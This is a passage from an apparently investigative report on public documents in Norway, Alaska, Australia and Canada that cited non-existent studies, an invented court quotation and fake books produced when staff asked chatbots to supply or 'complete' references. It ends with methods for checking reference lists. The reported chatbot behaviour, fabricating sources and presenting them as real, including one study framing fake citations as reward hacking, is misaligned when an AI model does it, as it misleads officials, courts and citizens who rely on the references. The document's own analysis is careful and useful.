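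The chat logs suggest that a lack of training was not the only problem. According to Giske and colleagues, the project leader told ChatGPT not to check the quality of the text and sources. ChatGPT could not have checked them reliably anyway, but the instruction is hard to reconcile with a careful process.

### Whether the false research mattered

PwC concluded that the invented references had not affected the proposal. The municipal council had decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools, so in PwC's view the direction was clear before anyone used ChatGPT.

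That argument holds for the general direction but not for the details. The 2021 decision did not name the eight schools, and PwC itself found it unclear what had determined the proposed structure. The council had also said that educational quality must carry weight and that any change needed a systematic analysis. The chapter with the false references was about how school size affects quality, so it addressed one of the questions the council wanted answered.

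In September 2025 iTromsø reported, based on the chat logs, that someone had asked ChatGPT which schools could close. This does not show that the working group used the answer. PwC, which had received the logs for its inquiry, saw no sign that AI had influenced the proposal. But PwC worked for the municipality, studied the organisation rather than individual conduct, and did not independently verify what it was told. Its finding is useful evidence of how the references came to be included, but weaker evidence of how the group chose the schools.

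The extent of AI use is also unclear. Giske and colleagues write in one place that the municipality used ChatGPT to generate the whole report and in another that AI generated part of it. The second account is safer, since they also found pages that the drafters had copied from other reports without credit.

### What happened in Tromsø

The municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports that Kari Henriksen, the director responsible for education, gave up her post. She said a leader has to take responsibility for errors in her area and someone else should lead the work on the schools. The South African departments, by contrast, suspended officials below the top level.

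Giske and colleagues also count the municipal director's departure among the consequences, though the connection is looser. He left at the end of September 2025, after new complaints from whistleblowers. By then iTromsø had also reported that the municipality might have awarded nearly 300 contracts, worth over 200 million kroner, in breach of procurement rules. iTromsø came across that story while looking into how the municipality had hired a consultant for the school report.

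The municipality at first refused to release the chat logs, arguing that they were not documents. iTromsø and two other news organisations appealed. After several months the county governor, who oversees municipalities for the Norwegian state, decided that the freedom of information law covers chat logs. In South Africa and the United States, the public still does not know what the drafters asked the chatbot to do.

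More than a year later, the municipality had still not decided which schools to close. In April 2026 Tromsø kommune's *Knowledge basis nursery and school structure Tromsø municipality* (2026) invited bids for a new background study.

### Alaska's phone policy

The Alaskan case is the earliest and smallest of the three. In October 2024 the state's education department posted a draft resolution directing it to write a model policy restricting phones in schools. The draft cited six sources. Claire Stremple, a reporter for the nonprofit news site Alaska Beacon, found that four of them were studies that do not exist. Her article appeared in the Juneau Empire as *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024).

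The four references named real journals, and their links worked but led to other articles. One cited a supposed study showing that phone bans improve students' performance, but its link opened an article called "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook". A program that only tests for dead links would have missed the mistake, which would have been obvious to anyone who opened the page.

The department's explanation changed as Stremple asked more questions. Its spokesperson, Bryan Zadalis, first called the sources "placeholders" that staff had meant to replace. The education commissioner, Deena Bishop, then acknowledged that she had used generative AI to create the citations. Zadalis added that he had written the draft and that Bishop had put it into an AI tool to look for more sources. Nearly the same thing happened in Tromsø, where the text was finished first and references were requested afterwards.

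Bishop said that she had noticed the error before the state board of education met and had sent its members the correct citations. The board adopted the resolution, but the version that she said it had voted on still referred to a fictitious 2019 study for the claim that pupils at schools with phone restrictions had less stress and better results. The citation for that claim now led to a real study, but it was about mental health and had not looked at academic results.

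The department changed the document on its website only after Stremple had asked for the missing studies. One of these had supposedly appeared in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*. The department put a real article in its place, which the *Malaysian Online Journal of Educational Technology* had published. US officials corrected the MAHA report in much the same way seven months later, keeping the claim but replacing the citation.

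Bishop said there was "nothing nefarious" about the mistakes and that they had caused no discernible harm. The direct harm was probably small, because the resolution only started work on a model policy and there is real research on phones and learning. One such study, whose author Stremple interviewed, found that smartphones affected college students' understanding of a course. Still, the board was voting on a document that did not disclose the use of AI and whose evidence was mostly invented when the public first saw it. Stremple reports no inquiry or disciplinary action.

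Board members had some reason to be alert to the problem, since they had heard presentations on generative AI in education on 8 October, the day before they took up the resolution (Alaska Department of Education and Early Development, 2024). The department later published guidelines on AI for schools. These include a disclosure that generative AI was used to help write them, according to KTOO's *Alaska education department publishes guidelines on developing AI policies in schools*.

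### Which withdrawal came first

Rest of World described South Africa's withdrawal of its draft AI policy in April 2026 as the first time a government had withdrawn a document over AI hallucinations. Tromsø had done so about a year earlier. PwC attributes the end of Tromsø's consultation and the withdrawal to the false references. It completed its inquiry on 30 June 2025, about ten months before South Africa's withdrawal.

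In both cases, the authorities had put a draft out for public comment and then withdrew the whole proposal, not just the reference list.

South Africa's withdrawal was probably the first by a national government over AI-fabricated citations. No earlier one seems to be on record, and the White House replaced the MAHA report with a corrected file rather than withdrawing it. But Rest of World did not limit its claim to national governments, and its own list of cases includes a Canadian province. The earliest known withdrawal at any level of government is Tromsø's.

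## Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for an independent review of an automated system that penalises jobseekers. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books that do not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a Federal Court judge. The government has since released many of the letters and emails about the errors, so what the department and Deloitte told each other is unusually well documented.

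### The system Deloitte reviewed

Australians on unemployment benefits usually have to meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises those who do not. Its software issues demerit points and penalties with almost no discretion, according to InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) reports that nearly 350,000 payment suspensions in the first quarter of 2025 affected more than 280,000 of the roughly 800,000 people with obligations.

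The department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to check whether the software's rules followed from the law and government policy. In the earlier "robodebt" scandal, the government had used automated calculations to demand money that many welfare recipients did not owe. Shortly before the department released Deloitte's review, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled payments under the newer system, as Austaxpolicy noted.

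Deloitte could not give an assurance that the system operated lawfully, according to the Australian Council of Social Service's statement *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*. This serious finding depended on Deloitte's account of what the law required, so errors in that account would give anyone who wanted to keep the system a reason to dismiss the review.

### How the errors came to light

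Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found errors in the report's references. On 22 August 2025 the Australian Financial Review, a business newspaper, asked Deloitte and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about four cited works. Emails the department released include the questions.

Two of the works were books supposedly by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, who confirmed that neither exists. The third, an article attributed to Carolyn Adams in a law journal, also seemed not to exist. The fourth was a real article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title. The newspaper also reported that Carney had argued against rigid conditions on welfare, while Deloitte had cited him in support of a recommendation about how to design the software.

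Deloitte called this last objection "largely academic in nature and in our view misguided". It argued that Carney's complaint was about inflexible systems, and that software built from separate modules would make room for human assessment. Deloitte's argument for modules is reasonable, but Deloitte could not credit it to Carney.

### One book in six footnotes

The invented work that Deloitte cited most was *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, supposedly published by Federation Press in 2021. Its subtitle described it as a study of Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits. The reference was plausible because Crawford had published a real book about the rule of law with the same press in 2017 and had written blog posts with similar titles.

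Deloitte first cited Crawford's non-existent book when describing its method. In the original summary volume, *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the firm wrote that its work had included a review of academic literature on administrative law and automated decisions. The footnote gave the book as its first example.

In the longer final report, Deloitte cited the book in six footnotes, each with a different page range, such as 47–9 or 122–5. Readers normally take page numbers to mean that somebody has found the supporting passage.

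On the evening of 22 August, about seven hours after the department asked for an explanation, Deloitte sent a table of "corrected" references. It replaced all six footnotes with the same book chapter, by Crawford and two colleagues, and gave no page numbers. It is possible but unlikely that one chapter supports six different points. Deloitte replaced the missing article by Adams, about regulating behaviour through social security, with a real article by her about the structure of the Information Commissioner's office. It put "Cf" before the citation, which tells readers to compare a source rather than rely on it.

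Deloitte seems to have kept the sentences and searched for real works by the same people. US officials did much the same with the "Make America Healthy Again" report three months earlier.

### The invented quotation

On 27 August the newspaper asked about a different kind of error, in the body of the report, where Deloitte had summarised *Amato v Commonwealth*, the leading robodebt case. Deanna Amato had sued the government over a robodebt demand, and the case ended in November 2019 with consent orders, which record an outcome both sides accept.

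Deloitte quoted "Justice Davis" as writing that "the burden rests on the decision-maker to be satisfied on the evidence" that a person owes a debt, and that no one's entitlements may be cut on the basis of an unsupported assumption. Deloitte cited paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's name is Jennifer Davies, and her orders contain no such passage and no paragraphs with those numbers.

Deloitte also attributed a second quotation to paragraph 30 when it came from paragraph 9. In three places it gave a case number that belongs to an unrelated migration case from 2021, two years after *Amato* ended.

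The quotation gave a court's authority to the principle that the government needs evidence about a person before it reduces their payments. The principle is sound, and the government had conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful. But the Federal Court had not stated the principle in those words, and a jobseeker fighting a suspension could have copied the quotation into their case.

That page had four sources in its footnotes, and when department staff later looked them up, they could confirm only one, a 2004 report on automated decisions.

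### What Deloitte told the government about the cause

Deloitte did not mention AI in its first explanation. In a draft press statement on 22 August, it said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". This was true of Carney's article, but Crawford's books had no corresponding sources. In its letter to the department that evening, Deloitte said the errors were limited to the footnotes and the reference list, but the *Amato* quotation showed within days that this was wrong.

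On 2 September Deloitte gave a fuller account in a letter to the finance ministry, which the Department of Finance later released. Just before delivering the review, Deloitte's staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house chatbot, to shorten an existing summary of *Amato* and to "complete and format" the citations. For the citations, staff gave the AI tools their full source list, the draft citations and a style guide. Deloitte confirmed that this had produced the false citations.

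This is one of the firmest admissions in the government cases because the supplier investigated its own work and named the tools and the tasks. It also fits what happened in Tromsø and Alaska, where the text came first and a chatbot supplied references afterwards. If a draft footnote contained only a surname and a topic, a chatbot asked to "complete" it would have been prone to invent the rest. MyAssist ran partly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the error-prone generation of models that Walters and Wilder tested in 2023.

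The account still leaves gaps. If the source list contained only real works, it is odd that the AI tools added a book and cited it six times, so the list may already have included works that a chatbot had suggested. A tool that shortens a summary normally removes quotations instead of adding one, so the *Amato* passage may also have been in the longer version.

Two web addresses in the original footnotes suggest that ChatGPT helped to find sources as well as format them. They end in a jumble of repeated site names followed by "+2" or "+10", which looks like the label that ChatGPT's search feature attaches to a statement to show the name of one site and the number of further sources. Somebody probably copied those references from a chatbot's answer.

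Deloitte also told the finance ministry that it had informed the employment department of the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had "at no point" told her department that AI was responsible. Deloitte withdrew the claim four days later, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*.

Deloitte also changed its account of how staff had checked the AI output. In the September letter, it said staff had reviewed the output in line with their training and company policy but had missed some errors. In an apology on 14 October, the chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)).

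### The corrected version

Deloitte delivered new versions of both volumes on 26 September, after a review led by its chief risk officer. The department put them online on Friday 3 October, before a long weekend in much of Australia. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, compared them with the originals.

| Part of the report | Original | Corrected version |
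|---|---|---|
| Two books attributed to Crawford | About a dozen references | Deleted |
| Paper attributed to Björn Regnell, a Swedish professor | Two references | Deleted |
| *Amato* case | Invented quotation, misspelt judge, wrong case number | Quotation deleted and summary rewritten |
| Use of AI | Not disclosed | Methodology names a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Recommendations | | Unchanged |

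The new disclosure is easy to misread because it covers only one of the two ways Deloitte had used AI. With the department's agreement, Deloitte had used a GPT-4o tool on the department's servers to help analyse the system's code. It had also used MyAssist and ChatGPT on the citations and the *Amato* summary, which the department had not approved. The corrected report discloses the code analysis, which nobody had linked to the false references, but does not mention MyAssist or ChatGPT, which Deloitte had blamed for those references in its letter to the finance ministry.

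Rudge called the disclosure "a confession, albeit buried in the methodology section". He was right that AI had caused the errors, but the September letter was better evidence of this than the disclosure.

In a note at the front of the corrected summary volume, *Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte maintained that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. The department agreed that the "substance" of the review was intact. Rudge replied that nobody could trust the recommendations, because "the core analysis was done by an AI" and Deloitte had at first concealed this. He also noticed that Deloitte had often replaced one false reference with "five, six or seven or eight" real ones. He thought this showed that the original claims had never been based on particular evidence.

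His point about the replacements is persuasive. A writer who took a claim from a source can name that source, and doesn't need to look for eight others after someone complains. But his point applies mainly to the passages on law and regulatory theory. Deloitte based its findings about the software on the code, staff interviews and internal documents, so those findings don't depend on an invented law book.

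Rudge's other argument goes further than the available evidence supports. Deloitte said that AI supported the code analysis and staff reviewed the results, which is not the same as AI doing the analysis. But Deloitte said that staff had reviewed the citations too. Outsiders cannot test the technical findings because Deloitte's interview records and internal documents are not public. They have to rely on Deloitte's word, and many of the sources they could look up turned out to be false.

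### What the department had checked

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations checked the footnotes before it accepted the report, but only for broken links and formatting. On 1 July an assistant director sent Deloitte a list of 12 corrections, which the department has released. Nine concerned broken links in 11 footnotes, and three concerned page numbers. Under the schedule, the department had until 2 July to send any further comments, and Deloitte had until 4 July to deliver the final version.

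This check could not have caught the invented books, because their references had no links. Somebody had to search for the titles.

Staff did that only after the newspaper asked questions. They checked both volumes footnote by footnote and marked about a third of the roughly 140 entries for the final report as needing review. Many of the faults were small, like a misspelt name or an old edition. But staff could not find about a dozen different works, several of which the newspaper had not asked about. Some of these may exist, so the number of invented references is uncertain. Tadros and Karp mention three non-existent academic references, which is probably too few.

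Some of the errors were in the department's own field. Deloitte cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act, the law behind the penalties, but staff noted that these sections do not exist. It also cited a 2018 overview of the Targeted Compliance Framework by the Department of Education, Skills and Employment. Staff could not find the overview, and the government did not create that department until 2020. People who worked on the framework every day had a good chance of noticing both mistakes in July.

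Even in the later check, staff marked another article by Carney as accurate in both volumes, although Deloitte had attributed it to a different journal in each.

The department could have looked up a cited book without compromising the review's independence. It might answer that it should not have been editing the sources in an independent review of its own system, but that is only a good reason not to argue with the findings. Rishniw wrote to Deloitte that the department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance", so it seems to have assumed that the firm had checked the sources.

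### How much Deloitte repaid

Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of its fee, and kept about A$342,000. Rishniw requested the repaid amount, which included sales tax, in a letter of 8 September, and finance officials gave senators the same figure a month later.

The sum was the final instalment under the contract. Rishniw argued that this payment depended on a final report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Neither side seems to have calculated what the errors had cost or how much of the work was still useful.

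Some reports say that Deloitte returned $290,000 of its $440,000 fee, almost certainly because they confused US and Australian dollars. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) gives the whole fee as A$439,000, or US$289,000. CFO Dive put the refund at about US$63,000.

### Questions in the Senate

Senators questioned officials at budget hearings in October and December 2025. On 8 October Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, got the finance ministry to disclose the size of the refund. Officials admitted they had learned of the errors from the press. They described Deloitte's behaviour as "troubling" but would not call it unethical. Pocock wanted a full refund, and her party was already promoting a bill to ban suppliers that behaved unethically from government work for up to five years.

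The next day Natalie James, then secretary of the employment department, told senators that Deloitte had not apologised. She corrected this in December, because Deloitte's letter of 22 August had apologised for "any inconvenience caused". Gorton's fuller apology came five days after James's first appearance.

By the hearing on 3 December, the finance ministry was investigating whether Deloitte had breached the code of conduct for government suppliers. Officials said a breach could lead to further repayments, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The partner responsible for the review was leaving the firm, and an unnamed source said the partner was "retiring". James believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check the AI output, but she did not know how many. The government had also told large consulting firms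 that they would have to disclose their use of AI on contracts.

The finance ministry had written to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of the firm's work. On 27 October it also wrote to Deloitte to ask whether other clients had raised similar concerns, and how the firm knew that its other reports did not contain the same errors. By the time senators discussed that letter, a report Deloitte had written for a Canadian province had also turned out to contain false citations.

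## Two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

In 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published two long policy reports that cited works that do not exist. Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote one, a staffing plan for the health system. Two professors led the government's work on the other, the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools, colleges and universities. Both reports came out under a Liberal government, but the Progressive Conservatives took office that autumn and dealt with most of the consequences.

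### Deloitte's health staffing plan

The province has trouble recruiting and keeping nurses and doctors. In 2023 it hired Deloitte to develop a long-term plan for its health workforce, and it released the 526-page plan on 29 May 2025. According to the government's announcement, *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025), the plan has more than 100 recommendations and ten-year projections for 21 occupations. Retention is the first area it lists.

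The government valued the contract at C$1.1 million in its 2023 announcement, *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded*. It eventually paid C$1,598,485, according to access-to-information records cited in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors*. The amount paid includes tax, but the province's 15% sales tax would explain only about a third of the gap, and the reason for the rest is unclear.

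On 22 November 2025 a local news site, The Independent (unrelated to the British newspaper), reported that at least four of the works Deloitte had cited did not exist or seemed not to. Its article *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* names three of them.

| Deloitte's claim | Article cited | Who says it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Financial incentives cost less in the medium and long term than recruiting and training new employees | "The cost-effectiveness of a rural retention program for registered nurses in Canada" | Martha MacLeod, a listed co-author |
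| Local recruitment is typically the most cost-effective strategy | "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada" | Gail Tomblin Murphy, a listed co-author |
| The pandemic increased the workload and stress of respiratory therapists in acute care | "The impact of COVID-19 on respiratory therapist workload and stress levels in Canada" | The society that owns the journal |

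MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, had researched rural nursing with her team, but she told The Independent that they had never analysed cost-effectiveness, "nor did we ever have the financial data to do it". Tomblin Murphy had worked on the economics of recruitment, but with only three of her six listed co-authors. The link in the reference to respiratory therapists worked but led to a different article in the same journal. Readers had found the same fault in Alaska's phone policy a year earlier.

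The fourth citation supported a claim about virtual care. The evidence against it is mainly The Independent's own search and Deloitte's later concession that all four citations were "incorrect". In using that word, Deloitte didn't quite admit that the work doesn't exist.

The first two claims matter most because they are about how to spend money. Retention bonuses also go to people who would have stayed anyway, so whether they save money depends on their size and on how many people they persuade to stay. Answering that takes research, and the false citation implied that MacLeod's team had done it for rural nurses in Canada. Deloitte's claims, as The Independent quotes them, are general arguments for paying staff to stay and for hiring locally. They include no amounts, and the press reports do not link them to a particular recommendation. The claim about respiratory therapists is uncontroversial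 and would probably have been accepted without a source.

### What Deloitte admitted

By the afternoon of 22 November, Deloitte had acknowledged to the health department that the four citations were wrong and agreed to review all the others, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*. Three days later, it said in an unsigned statement quoted by CTV News that AI "was not used to write the report" but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". Deloitte promised corrections, which it said would not affect the findings, and stood by its recommendations.

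It is unclear what "support" means here. Deloitte did not answer when the news agency The Canadian Press asked (*Feds defend $1.1-million Deloitte contract for AI advice after firm admitted mistakes*, 2025). In Australia, by contrast, the firm had told the finance ministry which tools its staff had used and for what.

Each of the three titles nearly repeats the claim it supposedly supports, down to "workload and stress levels". Titles of real articles rarely match a sentence so closely. One would expect this if somebody had written the claims first and then asked a chatbot for sources, as happened in Tromsø and Alaska. Chris Bruce, a resident who complained to the province's accounting regulator, called this "a very backwards way to do research" in The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*. He said researchers should review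 the literature first and then draw conclusions from it.

Bruce also accused Deloitte of acting in bad faith to "sell a particular path". The four citations are not enough to show that, because a drafter who sincerely believed that local recruitment saves money could have asked for a source just as carelessly as one trying to sell the idea.

The plan came out five weeks before the Australian report, so Deloitte's Canadian staff could not have learned from the Australian affair when they wrote it. But the Australian errors had been in the international news for more than a month when The Independent published its story. Deloitte had time to check its recent work for other governments, and apparently either did not check this plan or missed the false citations.

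### Whether the plan still stands

The province did not withdraw the plan. In March 2026 Deloitte said it had corrected a small number of the plan's citations, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). Deloitte had also reviewed the citations itself. Its first corrections in Australia had been unreliable, so an outside check would have been more reassuring.

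The health department defended the plan on narrower grounds than Deloitte. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) reports the department's view that the plan's long-term value "lies in the occupational forecasting model" and that the false citations did not affect the model. This is probably right, because a forecast of how many nurses the province will have and need depends mainly on data about staff and patients, not on an article about retention bonuses. But the department's defence does not cover the advice the province had also paid for on how to address the shortages, which depends much more on research about recruitment and pay.

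### The regulator and the press statement

The regulator, Chartered Professional Accountants of Newfoundland and Labrador, decided to investigate Bruce's complaint about Deloitte's conduct but told him in a letter of 28 May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. Brake reports that the province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with the regulator. Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, is registered but had no part in the report. The work was management consulting, and none of the regulator's members had been involved.

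Bruce objected that, until a mark on the last page, the plan carries only the name "Deloitte", which both companies use. He called this "reputational laundering". Ryan Stack, who teaches accounting at Acadia University, said more mildly that the consulting arm benefits from the audit arm's reputation. The professional rules that helped build that reputation did not apply to this work, which matters for a government that assumes a famous accounting firm has checked its sources.

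Brake also obtained internal emails about the government's first response to The Independent. On 20 November, two days before the story appeared, a communications official circulated a draft statement marked as approved by Health Minister Lela Evans, her deputy and "Deloitte". Within an hour, Deloitte had requested "a small edit". The next day, Evans was "not comfortable" with the text and wrote her own, which the department eventually sent out.

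The department told Brake that it had consulted Deloitte only to get the timeline of the citation review right. That would be a reasonable thing to ask a supplier, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the department blacked out the draft and the edit. Even if the explanation is true, the officials should not have listed Deloitte among those who approved a statement about Deloitte's errors. Jim Dinn, leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP), said it "smacks of a lack of transparency and a conflict of interest".

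### The Education Accord

The Liberal government set up the Education Accord in January 2024 and appointed Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, education professors at Memorial University, to lead it. They consulted teachers, experts and the public, and the government released the final report on 28 August 2025. The report contained 110 "calls to transformation", according to the announcement, *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025). The project cost about C$755,000.

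Two weeks later, on 12 September, the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada reported that at least 15 of the cited articles and documents did not exist. Bernard Davis, the education minister at the time, put the total number of sources at 450, which means at least about 3% did not exist. The percentage for Deloitte's plan cannot be calculated because the press reports do not give the number of sources it cites or the number The Independent checked.

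The best-known false source is *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly a 2008 film from Canada's National Film Board. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) traces it to the University of Victoria's style guide, for which the university had made up the film to show students how to cite one.

A language model could have learned the example from the style guide and repeated it as a real source, or a person formatting the reference list with the guide open could have pasted it as a template and forgotten to delete it. The example is therefore weaker evidence of AI use than it looks. A pasted template is less likely to explain the other 14 or more false sources, and educators interviewed by CBC thought generative AI had probably invented them.

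Davis rejected this. VOCM (2025), a local radio station, quotes him as saying "Absolutely not" and calling it "preposterous" to think that someone had asked AI to generate the whole accord. He was denying a much stronger claim than was needed to explain the errors, since a chatbot could have supplied 15 references to a report that people had written. He also admitted that he did not yet know how the errors had occurred, so he could not rule AI out.

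### Who added the false sources

Burke and Goodnough acknowledged the errors but denied introducing them. They told CBC on 15 September that they did not know where the errors had been made and could "only assume that it happened with the government" after they had submitted the report. They had described the report in a joint statement as their own work with "significant written input" from committee members and others.

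In late November, the education department, now under the Progressive Conservatives, contradicted Davis. It called the "inaccurate citations and references generated by AI" unacceptable and promised strict review and human verification of any use of AI "within government". The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* interpreted this as a hint that the professors were right.

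The first part of the statement is fairly good evidence of AI use, because the department was responsible for the report and had more than two months to investigate it. But the department did not name a tool or a person, or explain how it knew. The second part is much weaker evidence about who was at fault, because a promise to supervise AI in government does not establish that an official used it on the accord. The new ministers also had little reason to protect their predecessors' project, which Paul Dinn, the new education minister, had called unnecessary while in opposition.

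If Burke and Goodnough still have the version they submitted, comparing its reference list with the published one would show whether the 15 sources were already there. Neither they nor the government appears to have published the submitted version.

### One government, two responses

The government treated the accord more strictly than Deloitte's plan. It took the accord offline in September 2025 and later hired Brack and Brine, a research and editing firm in Labrador, to review every reference. The department first expected to finish the corrected version within weeks, then promised it for the new year. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have been released. Deloitte's plan was still on the government's website when The Independent published its findings, and stayed there while Deloitte checked its own citations.

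Neither approach worked very well. The outside review of the accord was more credible, but it apparently left the province without a published version of its ten-year education plan for more than a year. Deloitte's review kept the staffing plan in use, but the public has to take the firm's word that the remaining citations are sound.

The difference is hard to justify by what was wrong with the documents, since both had false sources and, according to their defenders, sound recommendations. Davis said the accord's false citations "never impacted the body of the report", and Deloitte said much the same of its own report. The forecasting model gave the health department a reason to keep using the staffing plan, but the department could have taken down the text and kept the model.

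Responsibility was clear for the report bought from Deloitte. The firm said it was "fully responsible for the quality of our work, including the accuracy of report citations", in a statement quoted in The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. Nobody has accepted that responsibility for the accord. The professors pointed to the government, which has not publicly identified anyone.

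Deloitte does not seem to have repaid any money so far. Premier Tony Wakeham said in November 2025 that he would discuss with his staff whether to ask for a refund. In March 2026 the health department was still "reviewing options related to compensation", and no repayment appears to have been announced since. The Australian government had requested its partial refund within three weeks of learning about the errors in the Australian report.

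The contract may be part of the reason. The Canadian Press obtained a copy and found nothing in it about whether or how Deloitte could use AI, so the province cannot easily argue that the firm broke a rule on AI. It could still argue that a report with invented sources is poor work, whether a person or AI invented them.

### Premier, opposition and unions

Wakeham dismissed the accord's errors in October 2025 as "embarrassing to the Liberal government", and his office told The Independent that it was "not prioritizing" a review of AI policy. The second case changed that position, and within two days of the report on Deloitte's plan he had asked a minister to work out guidelines. In December the province began to change its tender documents. Wakeham told reporters that "when you hire professional organizations to prepare reports then you don't expect" such errors.

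Jim Dinn said he was "disgusted" and called for strict regulation of AI in government. "You're playing with people's lives," he told The Independent. Jerry Earle, the president of NAPE, a large public-sector union, said an employee who made the same error would probably face discipline. He was also worried about plans to bring AI into the health system. Deloitte had recommended in the staffing plan that generative AI be used to support clinical decisions. It had also recommended that the province's health authority investigate using a "digital human teammate", an AI agent that could interact with hospital patients.

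The teachers' union, the Newfoundland and Labrador Teachers' Association, was more cautious about the accord. In *NLTA concerned with recent information surrounding Education Accord NL* (2025), its president, Dale Lambe, said that teachers had taken part "in good faith" and called any suggestion of fabricated references "troubling".

Yvette Coffey, the head of the nurses' union, calculated that the cost of Deloitte's plan could have paid for 14 full-time nursing positions for a year. She was also concerned that the province was still using the firm. In June 2025, the province had chosen Deloitte to review nurse staffing at several hospitals and care homes, a study it had promised her union. The review, which The Independent had expected in the spring, became public in October 2026 (Strickland, 2026, *NLHS Core Staffing Review Now Publicly Available*).

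## How to check a reference list, and what a check would have caught

The people who found these false references mostly used search engines, journals' websites and the telephone, and the drafters could have done the same before publication. A full reference check establishes whether each cited work exists, whether the reference describes it correctly and whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. Working in that order makes sense because looking up a title usually takes a minute or two, while reading a study can take an hour.

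### Does the work exist?

If a reference has a DOI, the checker can enter it on the DOI system's website and see within seconds where it leads. Software can do the same for arXiv and PubMed identifiers and for ISBNs, according to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which describes a checking program. Somebody still has to compare the title on the page with the title in the reference, because a working link can open the wrong article, as the links in Alaska's invented references did.

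Many references in policy documents have no identifier, so the checker has to look where the work should appear, such as the journal's table of contents, the publisher's catalogue or the institution's website. If the stated pages belong to a different article, the reference is wrong. A general web search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of an error. A library catalogue can help find books, and a web archive can help find reports that have moved. As a last resort, the checker can write to a listed author or the journal's editor.

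This step would have exposed all six fictitious entries in South Africa's AI policy, since each gives a journal, an issue and a page range. A person probably needs a minute or two to check a work that turns up at once, and ten minutes or more for one that does not. The program presented in *CheckIfExist* (2026) searches three large databases of academic works and returns results within seconds.

The main drawback is false alarms. *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Veerbeek, 2026) describes a search for invented references in 136,471 articles by researchers at Dutch universities. Software looked up each DOI and title, a language model searched the web for references still unmatched, and people examined the most suspicious cases by hand. Fewer than one in ten of these cases were fabricated. The rest included works from before the internet, translated titles, book chapters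 behind paywalls and grey literature (reports and other material that academic publishers do not handle).

Government documents cite a lot of grey literature. No academic database is likely to contain the 28 public submissions in South Africa's reference list, so a program that reported every missing entry as suspicious would have flagged all of them.

### Do the details match?

A checker who has the work open can compare its authors, title, journal, year and page numbers with the reference in less than a minute. Software can do this too. This comparison would have caught Deloitte's wrong title for Carney's article, and it catches some fabrications built from parts of real works.

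İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found 13 fabricated references in 50 survey papers on language models. Nine combined elements of real publications, typically a real paper's subject with invented authors and an altered title. Two had the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted, so a program that checked only the identifier would have accepted them. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. Five had titles so altered that the search no longer found the original paper, and İlter had to read the entries to find them.

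Many references with mismatched details are real. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checker, which flagged seven as particularly suspicious. All seven were real works, and most had a missing DOI or a title that had changed between versions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sensibly counts a real work with the wrong year or journal as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. A drafter has to correct the entry either way, so the distinction matters more to someone deciding how far to trust the rest of the list.

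### Does the work support the claim?

For this step, somebody has to find the relevant passage and check whether the study covers the same people and period as the sentence that cites it, gives the same figure, and states its findings as firmly. This check would have caught the US report's use of a study of college students as evidence about children, as well as several of the White House's replacement citations.

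It is by far the slowest part of the check. At an average of 15 minutes per footnote, the 522 in the US report would take one person about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. A commission with 100 days and the support of several government departments could have done this.

Software can do some of the work. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a program that finds each cited paper, picks out the passages that bear on the claim and suggests a verdict for a human reviewer. The program took a median of 11 minutes per manuscript. In a test on eight manuscripts, its verdict matched a human's 71% of the time. In most disagreements, the program called a claim partially supported when the human thought it fully supported.

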